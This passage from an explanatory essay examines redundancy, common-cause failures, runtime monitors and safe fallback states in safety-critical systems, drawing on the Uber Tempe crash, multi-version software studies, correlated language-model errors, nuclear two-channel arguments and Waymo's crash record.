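The right label might not have saved her, because the software didn't expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while the label "pedestrian" stayed the same. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated that something was crossing the road at walking pace, even with the wrong labels. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep these positions.

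The braking rules made things worse. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software didn't warn the operator that the delay had started. It also didn't brake hard to soften the impact if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

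Uber had also removed two layers of protection. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre re-created the crash on a track with a dummy, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

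The other missing layer was a second operator, whom Uber had stopped using about five months earlier. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. But it also noted that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

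The situation was ordinary. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may well be true, but Uber revised the software knowing exactly what had happened, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle a situation Uber had not anticipated.

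### When two detectors fail together

Redundancy means having more than one component do the same job. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If their misses are independent, both detectors will miss 1 person in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, that defeats both at once. The chance that both miss is then

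0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, or 100 times as often. The shared misses, called common-cause failures, account for nearly all of the total. Adding a third detector that fails in the same fog would barely change the total.

Uber's car had radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras, but one program combined their data into a single label and a single predicted path. An error in that program affected every later step.

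Detectors can fail together even without a shared fault. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, and each of two detectors misses 10% of those at random and nobody else. Each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 if their failures were independent. Separate teams tend to find the same cases hard, so building two detectors separately doesn't make their failures independent.

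Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this on ordinary software in the 1980s. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification without discussing it with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

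Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if they had failed independently. One version failed on 97 inputs, and a version from the other university also failed on 94 of them. Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in geometry. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

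Redundancy would still have helped a good deal. According to the published failure counts, a single version failed on an average of 702 inputs per million. A majority vote among three versions would have failed on about 37 per million, counting the vote as failed whenever at least two of the three versions fail. That is about one-nineteenth of the single-version rate, but about 34 times the rate expected if the versions failed independently.

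Knight and Leveson could measure the overlap because their programs failed fairly often, but nobody can measure it at the failure rates that aviation needs. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers might think the system is 1,000 times more reliable than it is.

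### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

Learned models may have even more in common than the students' programs, since developers often train them in similar ways on overlapping data. The best recent measurements come from language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that two models both fail from the chance that, when they do, they give the same wrong answer. This distinction matters because a system that compares the two answers can detect the failure when they differ.

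Language models are often wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, where chance would give 13%, and 60% of the time on another. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. This is a problem for anyone building a redundant system, who would naturally pick the most accurate models.

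Majority voting doesn't necessarily correct misclassifications, because models can make the same mistakes. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

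Mixing model families may not help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to judge whether claims are true. With one type of probe, the rate of false agreement was 8.4% within a model family and 8.9% across families. With another type, it was 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. On every dataset, the average rate was higher than it would be if errors were independent.

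These results may not carry over directly to cars, because two language models receive the same question, while a camera and a lidar receive different information about the same street. That is a good reason to diversify the sensors as well as the networks.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Another approach is to pair a complex channel (a complete path from sensors to action) with one so simple that it may have no faults. The Sizewell B nuclear power station does this. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is faultless. Its backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

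*Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows why a complex channel paired with a simple one supports a stronger claim than two channels that are merely reliable. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails when needed, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one emergency.

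1. If B is perfect, the system works, because one channel is enough.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's perfection is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't vary from one emergency to the next. A's failure today therefore tells us nothing about it, and the two probabilities multiply:

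probability that the system fails ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, multiplying them gives a system failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 emergencies. This multiplication is wrong for two channels that are merely reliable, because an emergency in which one fails is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too.

Step 4 holds if pA and pB are known numbers. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and one doubt can affect both. Take an assessor who is 90% sure that the engineers understood the task, in which case pA is 0.0005 and pB is 0.005. If they misunderstood it, both are 11 times higher. The average values are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is

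0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 × 0.055 ≈ 0.000033

which is more than three times the one in 100,000 that we get by multiplying the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby address this problem by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels that is certain to defeat the system, so the limit becomes C + pA × pB. They suggest 10^-5 for C, in line with British nuclear guidance. With that value, the limit in the example is about 2 × 10^-5. If better engineering reduced both pA and pB to 10^-4, their product would fall to 10^-8, but the limit would stay at about 10^-5, almost all of it from C, which is judged rather than measured.

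In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood argue that the two estimates can be independent in a narrower case, where all that matters is whether a computer finishes its calculations on time. Engineers check one channel by measurement and the other by mathematical analysis. Both channels would still fail if someone had set the deadline too late, a possibility Burns and Littlewood leave out.

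Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that the assumption in step 2 is cautious as long as neither channel has failed, but can become far too optimistic afterwards. If A fails in use and B works, the assessor has to conclude from this one success that B is certainly perfect, which is absurd. This follows because, under step 2, an imperfect B would have failed too.

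If a car used this design, a learned classifier couldn't be channel B, because we already expect it to make errors. Channel B could instead be a brake that acts whenever the lidar measures something solid within stopping distance, without using labels. Engineers could verify that rule, but B is perfect only if it never misses a real obstacle, and heavy rain or a dark surface that reflects little laser light might make it miss one. On an open road pB could be close to 1, and the limit would then be no better than pA alone. The argument suits a reactor much better, because danger there can be detected by measuring temperature or pressure. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a brake that fails in every downpour would not meet that condition.

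A brake that either channel can trigger alone misses fewer real dangers, but it also responds to the false alarms of both channels, so it would stop for plastic bags.

### Monitors and unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks a system as it runs and raises an alarm if something is wrong. The monitor doesn't have to do the system's job, so it can be much simpler.

A separate monitor has to be connected properly. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. The tanks that fed two of its engines ran empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was sending the pumps the right commands, but a fault kept them from arriving. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Littlewood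 and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what matters for safety, such as the fuel in each tank, because a component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft runs out of fuel.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, proposes a monitor that withholds a classifier's label when it rates the label as probably wrong, so that the rest of the system can respond. For example, a car's classifier might label 98% of images correctly, and its monitor might withhold three-quarters of the wrong labels, along with the right labels for 3% of all images. The car then gets a right label for 95% of images, a wrong one for 0.5% and no label for 4.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the car does without a label. It might check a map, wait for the next image or slow down.

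Monitors can examine the input, the probabilities the network gives each label, the activity of its neurons, or the disagreement between several networks. A cruder check might have worked in Tempe, where the software changed Herzberg's label several times in about three seconds, a clear sign that it couldn't identify what was ahead. A rule to slow down for any object whose label kept changing would have been easy to write, though it would have caused some unnecessary braking.

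Many monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, such as the first snow of the year. Zoppi and colleagues point out that this requires a precise description of familiar inputs, which is hard to provide for photographs. A network's confidence is a poor substitute, because common kinds of network can assign near-total confidence to their answers on inputs far from any training data. Models that estimate an image's probability can also fail badly. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models, trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

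Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. An adversarial example can differ from a training image by just one step in each colour value, and a sign too far away to read may look like thousands of other distant signs.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 99% of those but also 1% of ordinary images. Then only about 1% of its alarms are real, and at 30 images a second it raises a false alarm about every three seconds. Engineers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but consecutive images are so similar that a false alarm often repeats, and waiting leaves less time to brake.

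### Falling back to a safe state

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safe to do next. Trains can stop, and Zoppi and colleagues note that railway systems already treat a component as faulty if it stays silent for too long. For driverless cars, the usual aim is a "minimal risk condition", which an Arizona order quoted by the NTSB defines as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop.

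Choosing the safe state can require a correct classification. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a backup system that can keep it flying, perhaps less efficiently, until it lands. When a monitor shuts down a system to prevent a wrong output, the aircraft loses that system's function, which may also be dangerous. If a monitor wrongly shuts down a working system once in 10,000 hours, and one such shutdown in 1,000 leads to a crash, its false alarms alone would cause one crash every 10 million hours. That is 100 times the rate aviation allows for any one type of catastrophic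 failure.

Some tasks have no safe default even on the ground. A network that doses antibiotics can't protect a patient with a severe infection by withholding the drug. The designers can have the network recommend a dose and let a doctor decide. But then the doctor has to keep checking recommendations that are nearly always right, and Uber's operator had stopped doing that kind of checking.

### Results from driverless cars

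Waymo's driverless cars combine many of these ideas. They have cameras, radar and lidar, as well as a backup computer and backup braking and steering. They are designed to pull over if they can't continue. By January 2025 they had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's researchers estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

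Waymo made this comparison itself, and it covers only about a fifth of the 275 million miles needed to compare deaths. The results are still good evidence that a car can make many classification errors and rarely hurt anyone. We can't tell from them how much redundancy contributed, since Waymo's cars may also have better classifiers than Uber's did and drive more cautiously than people.

Redundancy within each car also can't protect against a fault in software that every car runs. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some of them had driven into chains and gates across the road. Unlike one driver's mistake, such a fault can cause the same accident repeatedly in every city where the fleet operates, until someone notices and fixes it.
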